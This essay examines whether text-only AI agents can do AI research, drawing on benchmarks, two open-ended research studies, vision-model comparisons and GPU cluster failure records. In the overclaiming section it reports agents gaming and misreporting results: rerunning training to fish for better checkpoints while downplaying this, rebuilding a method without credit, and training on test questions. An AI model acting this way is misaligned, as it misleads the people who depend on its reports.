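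Agents have also begun to improve the programs that run them. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a research agent rewrite its own code for eight days. It found seven successive improvements, and the final version matched or exceeded an agent that engineers had developed over two years, including on MLE-bench and FML-bench. The underlying models stayed fixed while the agent changed its code, and each change was kept or rejected based on a score.

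### Working on images without seeing them

Some of MLE-bench's competitions are about images, such as identifying dog breeds or finding cancer in tissue samples. A text-only agent can still work on these because its own model never has to process the images. It writes a program that loads them from disk, trains a classifier on them and prints the classifier's accuracy on images held back from training. If the accuracy is 84%, the agent might try a larger network or a different learning rate and check the accuracy again.

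*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) drew on runs of this kind. The agents attempted 40 tasks with images, video or audio, each with 24 hours on one GPU, and some agents used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that takes only text. The runs produced enough scored solutions to assemble 1,000 pairs for comparison. So a text-only model can do such work, though this doesn't show whether it does so as well as a model that can process images.

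*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents trying to speed up the training of a classifier for small photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by cutting the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. An agent can find that improvement using a timer and an accuracy figure, without knowing what the photographs show.

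Looking at examples would help more when the data itself is faulty. Suppose 300 of 10,000 animal photos have the wrong label. The agent can train several classifiers and list the photos where they confidently disagree with the label. If the list has 500 photos, some will be mislabelled wolves and others will be correctly labelled dogs that look like wolves. A person could sort them in about an hour. A text-only agent could delete all 500 and check whether accuracy rises, but it would also lose the difficult dogs, which are useful for training. If the held-back photos contain the same labelling errors, the accuracy figure would be misleading too.

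A tool that translates images into text would probably resolve most of the dog and wolf cases. It would help less with a problem that nobody has thought to look for. If most photos of cancerous moles in a dataset include a ruler, a classifier may learn to detect rulers, and a person flicking through the photos might notice the rulers within minutes. An agent without sight could find the problem by covering parts of each photo and measuring how the classifier's output changes, but it would need a reason to run that test.

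Benchmarks probably understate how much it matters to look at the photos. The test photos in a competition usually come from the same source as the training photos, so a classifier that relies on rulers in the photos instead of what it is supposed to detect can still score well.

One Vals AI task comes closer to requiring sight. The agent builds an automated judge, based on a small Google model, that checks whether web apps work. GPT-6 Astra settled on a judge that reads only source code. It did well in development but agreed with human graders only 67.8% of the time on new apps. GPT-5.6 Sol tried and dropped a source-only design, and its final judge also ran the apps in a browser and took screenshots. That judge reached 77.9% agreement, while the two human annotators who agreed with each other most often did so 93.6% of the time. The two judges differed in many other ways, so the ten-point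 gap between them can't all be attributed to screenshots. Even in the better judge, the small model could process the screenshots while the agent only wrote the code around it.

### Tests of open-ended research

Most of these benchmarks give the agent a specific number to improve, but researchers often don't know which number to improve. Two studies in 2026 tested agents on something closer to a whole research project.

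In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses a model's earlier mistakes to teach it. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and was told to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline.

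On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and at similar running times it achieved 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods the model had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still didn't match SDPO's performance. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Knowing the method wasn't enough to match its results, so at least part of the difficulty lies in making an idea work.

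This is a comparison with one human method, chosen because it succeeded, and most human researchers given the same budget would presumably not have matched it either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also points out that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This may have lowered the model's score.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personality traits of language models. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data has become unreliable because the data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the web. An author of each paper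 then graded the result as if reviewing it for a major conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They set up GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

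Both papers failed anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into most of the same problems, but it used up its budget in just over two days.

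Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in their final self-reviews either, so hostile grading probably doesn't explain the rejections.

### What caused the failures

The two studies report nine main failures between them, which the table sorts by cause. The sorting is a judgement call, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether some failures reflect poor judgement or a lack of creativity.

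| Cause | Kirgis and colleagues | Owen and Bye | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Misjudging what counts as good research; not abandoning dead ends; poor use of time and money | Giving up on a method that works | 4 |
| Research design | Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | No new method close to the human one | 2 |
| Overclaiming | | Rerunning near-identical training until chance produced a better score; overstating novelty | 2 |
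| Reliability | Forgetting instructions during a long project | | 1 |
| Perception | | | 0 |

Fable 5's overclaiming was fairly blatant. In its working notes, it described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in the write-up. Other agents have cheated more directly on PostTrainBench, where some trained on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded.

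The closest thing to a perception failure was in presentation. GPT-5.6 Sol's draft had badly formatted figures, and one of the Opus papers had no figures in its main text, where the original had 15. A text-only system can count a paper's pages with a command, but it would have trouble noticing that two labels overlap. Such flaws could make its work harder for people to read, though the reviewers objected mainly to the experiments and reasoning.

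The zero is evidence that adding vision to a text-only system would leave the main obstacles in place on projects like these, but not that perception never matters in AI research. All three projects dealt with text or tables, so there was little to look at. The models can also take images, which may have saved them from errors that a text-only system would have made.

### The selection effect

Benchmark designers have good practical reasons to choose tasks that run in a terminal and can be scored automatically. Each trial run in FML-bench, for example, has to finish within 40 minutes on one GPU, so that a full attempt takes days rather than months. But success on the chosen tasks doesn't show how much work was left out. Suppose AI R&D takes 1,000 hours of labour. An agent that solved every benchmark task would leave 100 hours for people if 900 of those hours could be made into tasks, but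 500 hours if only half could.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity", by which they mean that an agent can improve every phase of its own life cycle. They divide that life cycle into six phases, from pre-training to cluster orchestration, and compare 13 benchmarks by how many of these phases each one covers. Only Singularity-Bench gets their top rating, but because all six phases are software, a benchmark can get that rating without covering any physical work.

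The next table uses the eight layers of AI R&D instead. The last three layers (chip design, chip manufacturing, and data centres and power) share a column because none of these tests covers them.

| Test | Choosing experiments | Code and data | Running training | Analysing results | Operating clusters | Chips, data centres and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Partly | Yes | Small runs | Partly | No | No |
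| RE-Bench | Partly | Yes | Small runs | Partly | No | No |
| PaperBench | Little; the paper supplies them | Yes | Small runs | Partly | No | No |
| PostTrainBench | Partly | Yes | One GPU | Partly | No | No |
| FML-bench | Yes, towards a given goal | Code only | Shared software does it | Partly | No | No |
| Singularity-Bench | Partly | Yes | Four GPUs | Partly | Software side only | No |
| Vals RSI Index | Partly | Yes | Up to 16 GPUs | Partly | No | No |
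| Owen and Bye | Yes, towards a given goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Yes, for a given question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fixing rented machines | No |

The two entries under operating clusters involve only typing. In Singularity-Bench, the agent has four hours to share 16 GPUs among 28 models, a scheduling problem that doesn't include replacing dead GPUs. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' runs, four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, and the agent fixed them. If a GPU had burnt out instead, the agent could probably have rented another and left the repair to the owner's technicians. Renting is a convenient way to delegate physical work, but it depends on somebody else having spare machines in good order.

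Much of the work that benchmarks leave out is also text-based. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. So a gap between benchmark scores and useful work can't be explained only by a model's inability to see or do physical tasks.

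Larger benchmarks may start to run into hardware problems. OpenRSI, an open research community, is preparing tasks that take about 5,800 to 20,900 H100-hours per run, including training an image generator. A machine is more likely to break partway through a task that uses more machines or runs longer. If the organisers logged each time a person had to touch a machine and how long this delayed the agent, they would directly measure some of the physical work that current scores leave out.

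## Comparisons of models with and without vision

The projects in the two studies of open-ended AI research gave the agents little visual material. Comparing models with and without vision is a more direct test of how much vision helps. In AI R&D, that depends on what researchers use their sight for and how much of that work they could do from text instead.

### What researchers look at

| What people look at | Text substitute | What the substitute loses |
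|---|---|---|
| Plots of training runs and experiments | The logged numbers and statistics computed from them | Patterns that nobody thought to compute |
| Images and videos that a model trained on or produced | Labels, written descriptions, scores from a separate vision model | Faint or unexpected flaws |
| Interfaces and rendered web pages | The source code, plus the position and size of each element as the browser calculates them | Whether the page looks right, and whether animations run smoothly |
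| Figures in papers | Captions, prose, tables and any published data | Values that appear only in the figure, and the layout of diagrams |
| Robots and simulations | Logs of positions, speeds and forces | For robots, anything no sensor recorded, such as a part slipping |

The gap between models with and without vision is smallest when a computer drew the image from data that is still available. A plot is drawn from a log, and a program can print a simulation's complete internal state. A photograph has no such source data, and a list of its pixel values is no easier to interpret than the photograph. Web pages fall in between because code produces them, but their appearance also depends on fonts, screen size and the browser.

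People in research jobs show images to AI fairly often. Cheng, in *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality*, cites a January OpenAI report on ChatGPT use at companies, in which image uploads were the third most common tool in R&D roles, behind search and data analysis. This covers R&D of every kind, not only AI research, and a screenshot is sometimes the quickest way to pass on text. A researcher at a leading model company told Cheng's outlet that text might achieve the same result, but that describing visual relationships would take up a lot of context (the limited amount of material a model can process at once).

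### A loss curve as a picture and as numbers

Suppose a training run records its loss every 100 steps and the log now has 1,000 rows. Recent values are around 2.31, with random variation of about 0.02 from row to row. A person looking at the chart sees a jagged line that drops steeply and then levels off. A text-only agent has a column of numbers, but simple statistics recover most of what the person would look for:

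- **A spike.** The loss goes from about 2.31 to 3.90 in one row. The agent subtracts the median of the previous few rows and divides by the usual variation. The result is about 80, so there is no doubt about the spike.
- **A plateau.** The agent fits a straight line to the last 100 rows. With this much noise, the fit can detect a total fall of about 0.014 across those rows, which is less than the variation in a single value. A person would probably call the same stretch flat.
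- **A slow oscillation.** The loss drifts 0.01 above and below its trend, completing four cycles in 1,000 rows. This is hard to see on an unsmoothed chart because the noise is twice as large. The agent can remove the trend and measure how strongly each frequency is present. The uncertainty in that measurement is about 0.0009, so the oscillation stands out by roughly eleven standard errors.

The figures for the plateau and the oscillation assume that the noise is independent from row to row. In real logs, the noise in neighbouring rows is often correlated, which makes both tests less sensitive.

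Suppose a bug makes the run draw each batch at random from one of two data sources instead of mixing them. Batches of code have a loss of about 2.1 and batches of prose about 2.5. The average is still 2.3, the fitted line is flat, and no frequency dominates. On a chart that plots each row as a dot, a person would see two parallel stripes instead of one band. The agent could find the problem by counting how many values fall into each range, which would show two peaks. It could also notice that the values vary by 0.2 instead of 0.02, but if the bug had been there from the start, it might mistake this for ordinary noise.

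The person in this example didn't decide to test for two data sources. Someone looking at a chart can notice many kinds of oddities at once, whereas each statistic detects only one or a few. This is the main advantage a text-only system loses on plots, but it can reduce the loss by running a standard set of checks on every log, comparing the run with earlier ones, or printing a crude chart made of typed characters. It can also read the rows directly, since 1,000 numbers take up only a few thousand tokens.

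Reading the rows is impractical when a run records thousands of different measurements, but nobody looks at thousands of charts either. People also see patterns in noise, and investigating those patterns wastes computing time. Once someone has noticed the two stripes, a programmer can add a check for them to every later run. A text-only system is therefore probably at only a small disadvantage with loss curves, and that disadvantage should shrink as programmers add more checks.

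### Turning an image into text

When an image has no underlying numerical data, a text-only agent needs a tool that translates the image into text. In the usual arrangement, which Cheng describes, the tool may first use optical character recognition, which converts pictures of letters into characters. It generally uses a separate vision model for anything other than printed text. The tool then returns text, labels, coordinates or a filled-in form, and the agent either acts on the result or asks another question.

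Cheng reports that this is good enough for many routine tasks, and it may also use less computing power. Having a large multimodal model inspect a whole scanned page repeatedly is wasteful if the task needs only a few fields from it.

The main weakness is that the tool's description leaves out nearly all the information in the image. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, while a 200-word description has about 1,200 characters. Most of the information in the image is irrelevant, but the tool has to select what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter.

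Suppose an agent asks the tool how accuracy changes with model size in a paper's scatter plot. The tool correctly answers that accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 85%, but omits a cluster of five models far below the trend, all trained on the same dataset. That cluster might be the most interesting thing in the paper. The agent would get a good answer if it asked about outliers, but nothing in the first answer gives it a reason to ask.

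Asking for "anything unusual" helps, as does having the tool describe the image piece by piece. Both make the descriptions longer and slower to produce. Both also leave the vision model to identify what is unusual without access to what the agent has learned over the previous six hours of the project. The agent could include a summary of the project with each question, but it would have to choose the relevant parts without having seen the image.

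A multimodal researcher quoted by Cheng described a language model with a separate vision tool as a "blind" model with a smaller sidekick that can see. In a model trained on images and text together, visual information reaches the language part without passing through a written description. During reinforcement learning, the model can also learn from looking at its own output as part of the same sequence of actions. With a separate tool, training the agent doesn't automatically teach the tool what to look for.

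### Debugging by looking

Vision should make the greatest difference when an agent has to look many times, as it does when building something visual. Kimi K3, a multimodal model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, writes code, looks at a screenshot of the resulting page, and revises the code, a method Moonshot calls "vision in the loop". Cheng describes a test in which the development platform Puter introduced five visual errors into a website. Kimi K3 compared screenshots of the intended and faulty pages and found all five errors, with no false positives.

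Kimi K3 did well on this test, but a text-only agent might have too. Given an image of the intended page, a short script can subtract it from a screenshot of the actual page and list the regions that differ. The script would also flag harmless differences, such as slightly different smoothing of the letters, which someone would have to sort out. This method doesn't work without a reference image, which most new work lacks.

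*The Value of Multimodal Models*, a commentary on three multimodal releases in August, makes a stronger claim. It argues that many faults in interfaces, games and presentations appear only after rendering, and that a text-only agent's process for checking its own work breaks down if it has to rely on descriptions from a separate vision tool. The point about faults is surely right, because code can run without errors and still put a button on top of a paragraph.

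"Breaks down" seems too strong, because an agent can request a new description after every edit, and a browser can report that two elements overlap without using an image. The agent would work more slowly and miss more problems, particularly in animations, but it could still fix many. The commentary also relies largely on launch material from companies promoting vision features.

Using other people's software matters more to AI R&D than web design does. Cheng's outlet interviewed a researcher who had watched GPT-5.6 Sol open a browser, handle the login and permissions, upload code, and start a job on a training platform. A text-only agent might get stuck if the platform had only a graphical interface. The platform's operator could remove that barrier by letting the agent start jobs with a typed command, which many such platforms already allow. An AI company that wanted a text-only agent to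 do its research would have good reason to add such commands to its own tools.

### Model families that took only text

Until recently, some of the best open models couldn't take images, which provides a natural experiment. In August, Cheng reported that the latest general-purpose models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent were still mainly text-based, whereas Kimi K3 took images. *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (Willison, 2026) described Tencent's model of 29 August as taking text input with no vision.

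The split didn't last. On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash with built-in vision, retired V4-Flash and began phasing out V4-Pro. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had a separate model for visual programming by April, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu expands AI agent push with new vision-capable coding model* (2026). It brought vision into its main series in August with GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the three releases that *The Value of Multimodal Models* discusses. GLM-5.4 followed in November, also with visual understanding, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

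At least two of the three companies have since decided that vision is worth having in a general model. This is weak evidence that AI research requires vision, because both companies sell to customers who want to upload screenshots. When Z.ai's chief scientist asked users in June what the next model should include, they repeatedly asked for vision. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that training AI effectively doesn't require multimodality, although he also thinks companies must eventually develop it.

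While some models were still text-only, they did about as well on engineering as models with vision. Tencent ran an internal blind test on 203 engineering tasks, scored out of 4. Its text-only Hy4 preview averaged 2.99, Kimi K3, which has vision, averaged 2.94, and Z.ai's text-only GLM-5.3 averaged 2.92. The order means little because Tencent ran the test and its own model came first. But Kimi K3 should have had a clear lead if engineers constantly needed vision.

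Kimi K3 did lead on interfaces. It scored 1,679, the highest at the time, on the Frontend leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare the work of two models without knowing which is which. DeepSeek's text-only V4-Flash scored 1,577 on Arena's overall web development leaderboard. The leaderboards are separate, so the 102-point gap is only a rough comparison. If the scores were on one standard Elo scale, people would prefer Kimi K3's page about 64% of the time.

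Vision may not account for much of that preference. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. A model ten times larger would probably make better web pages even if neither could process images. The companies also used different training data and methods.

Adding vision can also make a model worse at text, at least for a while. Images and text compete for the same parameters during training. In Moonshot's experiments with an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, introducing images midway or late in training made the model's text abilities decline before they recovered. Including small amounts of visual data from the beginning generally worked better. Comparing models from different companies therefore measures the combined effect of the benefits of vision, any loss in text ability from adding it, and every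 other difference between the models.

### One model with and without vision

A better comparison would use one model and change only its access to images. DeepSeek came fairly close in August with its experimental vision version of V4-Flash. It kept the same 284-billion-parameter language model and added about half a billion parameters for vision, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*. DeepSeek then trained the combined model further. The model card, which Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp* reproduces, compares it with the text-only version of 31 July:

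| Benchmark | Text-only | With vision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Text tasks* | | | |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 83.9 | +1.2 |
| NL2Repo | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Cybergym | 76.7 | 75.3 | −1.4 |
| DeepSWE | 54.4 | 59.3 | +4.9 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 70.3 | 75.9 | +5.6 |
| DSBench-Hard | 59.6 | 63.6 | +4.0 |
| AutomationBench | 25.1 | 25.7 | +0.6 |
| *Tasks that include images or other media* | | | |
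| ApexBench | 26.2 | 36.5 | +10.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 25.2 | 27.3 | +2.1 |

On the last two benchmarks, ApexBench and Agents' Last Exam, the text-only model ignored everything that wasn't text. It still got 72% of the vision model's score on ApexBench and 92% on Agents' Last Exam, where it was also within a point of Claude Opus 4.8, which accepts images and scored 25.7.

The further training complicates the comparison because it may have improved the model in ways unrelated to images. The vision version gained an average of 2.6 points on the text tasks, where images should make no difference, so that figure is a rough estimate of the unrelated improvement. The gain on Agents' Last Exam is smaller than that and may not come from vision at all. The gain on ApexBench is still nearly 8 points after subtracting the average text gain, and almost 5 after subtracting the largest, so vision probably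 helped on that benchmark.

This comparison covers one model family, tested by its developer, and the model card doesn't give the proportion of tasks whose images contain essential information. It also doesn't include results for the text-only model with a translation tool, the condition that matters most here. Such a tool might recover most of the 8 points or hardly any. Ignoring the images is close to a worst case for a text-only system, since an agent with a command line would try to extract information from the files.

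A cleaner experiment could use a model like the one described in a480's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision (NVFP4)*, which connects V4-Flash to the vision component of a Moonshot model. Only the connector between them, which has about 40 million parameters, was trained. The language model is unchanged, so turning images off would give back the original V4-Flash. Running such a model on real research tasks with images on, with images off, and with images off plus a tool that describes them would separate the value of vision from the effects of size and further training. The result would be a lower limit on what vision can add, because the connector is small and better joint training might help the model use images better.

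### How reliably models see

These comparisons measure models' current vision, which is less reliable than human vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and 58% of the questions include an image. People typically took about a minute per question.

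The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Even a model with an independent 98% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row only 72% of the time.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), and more than half of the miscounts were close to the correct number. The 73% is high partly because over half of the questions include images. After adjusting for this, the models were still at least about twice as likely to answer wrongly when a question had an image.

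Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 14 points lower on vision with more reasoning. Across all 18 models, the average gain was 5 points on charts and 2 points on counting, compared with more than 28 points on following written constraints. One likely explanation for the smaller gains is that reasoning can correct a calculation error but can't recover a detail the model missed in the image.

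*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. However, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions in *Humanity's First Exam* that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary images. The models also had no tools, and an agent that can enlarge part of a picture or count objects with a script might avoid some of these errors. Only seven of the 136 groups of questions are about charts, and none of the categories is specific to AI research.

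Because multimodal models don't see as well as people do, a text-only system gives up less by lacking vision. When a chart's numbers are available in a file, reading them there is safer than reading the chart, even for a multimodal agent. When only the image is available, unreliable vision affects both kinds of system, because the tool that translates images into text for the text-only system contains a vision model that makes the same kinds of mistakes. The text-only system is worse off in this case because it can't check a doubtful description against the image.

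This partial consolation may not last. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on the stricter measure and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%. Anthropic's Claude Fable went from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. As vision models improve, multimodal systems will gain more from looking at images directly. Tools that translate images into text will also make fewer errors, but even an accurate description can still omit a cluster of outliers that nobody asked about.

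### Programmers who cannot see

Blind professional programmers are the closest human parallel to a text-only agent. They usually use a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a screen or sends it to a braille display. This works well for code, error messages, documentation and command-line output, so a large part of programming does not require sight.

The difficulties blind programmers and data scientists face tend to come from material made for sighted people. A diagram of a system may have no written equivalent, and a button in a programming tool may have an icon but no text label. A blind programmer can write the code for a web page and check its structure, but often needs a sighted person to confirm that it looks right. A blind data scientist can work from tables and summary statistics instead of charts. Some also turn data into sound, with a rising pitch for rising values,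 or print charts with raised lines they can feel.

Not all of this carries over to AI. For a blind programmer, listening to a long file line by line is slow, and getting an overview of unfamiliar code can be hard. A language model largely avoids these problems because it can process thousands of lines at once. But a blind programmer has touch, hearing, a lifetime of experience with physical objects, and colleagues who know the project and may mention something odd on a chart without being asked. A translation tool seldom points out such things unless the agent prompts it to.

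The blind people who succeed in the profession are also a selected group, since others may have left because the tools were too frustrating. Their success shows that the work is possible without sight, but not how much slower it is. Many of the same remedies would help a text-only agent, including text labels on buttons, written versions of diagrams, and a data file published with every chart. These take little work to add while making the button or chart, but much more if someone has to reconstruct the information from a picture later.

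## Operating records of clusters and data centres

Text labels and published data files would help an agent that can't see charts, but not one that has to replace a broken power supply. Company task lists barely cover hardware repair, and benchmarks leave it out. Several operators of large clusters have published better evidence, in records of what broke, how often, and how they got training going again.

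### One failure from start to finish

Suppose one GPU in a large training run stops responding. The steps below combine the procedures of three operators. The steps for recovering the run come from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and from Salpekar and colleagues at Meta. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs the machine afterwards.

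1. A monitoring program notices the fault (text). ByteDance's checks detect a lost GPU in about 10 seconds. Without them, the run would hang until a timeout, after about 10 minutes.
2. Software works out which machine is faulty (text). Meta's tool takes less than five seconds, even on 32,000 GPUs. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it picked out the right server 97.8% of the time.
3. The scheduler drops that machine from the job and brings in a spare (text). ByteDance's spares wait in a low-power mode, already tested and loaded with the necessary software.
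4. Training restarts from the last checkpoint (text). At Meta, this takes up to 10 minutes on a run with about 100,000 GPUs.
5. The faulty machine, now offline, runs many hours of tests, and a diagnostic model uses the results to choose a repair (text). Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts.
6. A technician carries out the repair (hands). Often this only means unplugging a part and plugging it back in, which engineers call reseating. Otherwise the technician replaces the part.
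7. The machine repeats the tests (text). If it passes, it returns to work. If it fails, it goes back to step 5, and after too many rounds an expert technician takes over the diagnosis.

Only step 6 always requires physical work, but it accounts for much of the repair time. Wen and colleagues note that machines spend many hours in testing and even longer waiting for technicians. These waits don't delay the training run, which has already resumed at step 4.

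Google's diagnostic model can mostly carry out step 5 without anyone looking inside the machine. It uses sensor readings, error messages, test results and a map of how the parts connect. If two GPUs go missing and both connect to the same internal data link, for example, the model diagnoses a fault in the link rather than in the GPUs. The system covers 93.9% of diagnoses on Google's H100 machines and 82.8% on a newer platform that uses Google's own TPU chips. A perception barrier is most likely to show up in the remaining cases, although some of them may just be complicated.

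Better diagnosis also reduces physical work because technicians make fewer wasted repairs. Google randomly assigned machines to the new system or to the company's older hand-written rules. The new system cut the average repair time by 18.3% on H100 machines and 16.1% on TPU machines. The H100 figure is fairly uncertain, with a standard error of 7.6 percentage points.

At smaller operators, people still do some of the steps that only require typing. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean training run on a cluster with 504 GPUs. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when training restarted automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted it. These medians are unreliable because there were only four automatic recoveries and 17 manual ones. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours, and Lablup links the long delays to failures at night and on weekends. A text-only agent running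 around the clock could have prevented a good part of this delay without physical access to the cluster.

### Failure records since 2024

The best-known record, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is already old. The paper reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs at Meta, about 78% of them with confirmed or suspected hardware causes. The counts in its table add up to 419, but the table gives the share for faulty GPUs, the largest cause, as 30.1%, although their 148 interruptions are 35% of the total.

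Meta's run used about 2,424 GPU-years (16,384 GPUs for 54 days), so there were about 0.17 interruptions per GPU per year. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 interruptions a day, or one every half hour.

Significant manual intervention was necessary only three times. This figure counts interventions needed to keep the run going, not every occasion when somebody had to touch a machine. If software replaced a faulty server with a spare and restarted training, that interruption counted as automated, even if a technician swapped the GPU the next morning. The low count therefore shows that steps 1 to 4 ran almost unattended in 2024, but it doesn't measure physical work.

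*SIGMA* (2025) describes training on a new type of AI chip, during which the share of hardware failures resolved without human intervention rose from 43% in March to 98% in July. This is a large improvement in recovery, but technicians may still have had considerable repair work to do.

Failure rates vary widely in records from 2025 and 2026. The table also includes *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a year-long study of a cluster built from second-hand GPUs. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

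| Record | What it counts | Per GPU per year | Per day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 unexpected interruptions; 16,384 GPUs, 54 days | 0.17 | 47 |
| Wan and colleagues | 155 incidents, leaving out planned code and data changes; 9,600 GPUs, about three months | 0.07 | 18 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day; about 32,000 GPUs | 0.10 | 29 |
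| Salpekar and colleagues, estimated | One failure every 18 minutes; 100,000 GPUs | 0.29 | 80 |
| Lablup | 17 failures; 504 GPUs, 55 days | 0.22 | 61 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | 58 incidents; 128 GPUs, one year | 0.45 | 124 |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because each operator defines a failure differently and the smaller clusters had few failures. Even Meta's own estimate for 100,000 GPUs is about 2.8 times what its measured rate implies, assuming its servers hold eight GPUs each. Larger runs depend on more network equipment, which might explain part of the difference. I'd treat 47 a day as a reasonable central figure, but it could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

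Failure rates also change as operators learn about their hardware. Faulty GPU computation was once the top cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, but its share fell to 7.4% after engineers fixed specific problems and began isolating faulty GPUs aggressively. After Meta added AMD GPUs to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's, the rate of training failures more than halved from its peak, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Meta now tests new machines for silent data corruption before they join a training run, using a check that catches more than twice as many cases as the vendor's own tool. These improvements all came from software and testing rather than faster repairs.

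### How many failures need a technician

Many interruptions go away without anybody touching the hardware. At ByteDance, restarting training on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting resolved 73% of failures. Some GPU errors need a reset or a reboot, which a command can also trigger.

Fewer records show how often somebody had to replace a part. In the second-hand cluster, only 8 of the 58 incidents required a replacement: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor.

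For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 eight-GPU servers, these figures give several rough estimates:

- If every hardware-related interruption in the Llama 3 record led to a repair, technicians would have about 37 repairs a day.
- If IBM's rate refers to servers, there would be 8 to 21 failures a day.
- If one interruption in seven needed a new part, as in the second-hand cluster, there would be six or seven repairs a day.

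If each repair takes two hours of a technician's time, including failed first attempts, the repairs would require between 13 and 74 hours of work a day, which two to nine people could do. The two-hour figure is a guess. A text-only system running a very large cluster would therefore need people for physical repairs, but it might need fewer than ten on a given day.

### Spare machines instead of quick repairs

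The number of spare servers a cluster needs depends on how long repairs take. The number of servers out of service at any time is roughly the number that fail each day multiplied by the days each repair takes. At 37 failures a day, one-day repairs would keep 37 of the 12,500 servers out of service, or 0.3%. Week-long repairs would keep about 260 out of service, or 2%.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* does this calculation for a million GPUs. With 20 server failures an hour and a one-day replacement time, 480 spare servers, about 0.4% of the cluster, would be enough. Epoch AI puts the loss below 1% even if replacement takes several days. By the same arithmetic, a five-day replacement time would require spares equal to about 1.9% of the cluster, which is higher than Epoch AI's figure but still not a serious obstacle.

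Repairs can realistically take a day or more. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that on the Delta supercomputer, it can take up to 48 hours to let running jobs finish, service a machine and reboot it.

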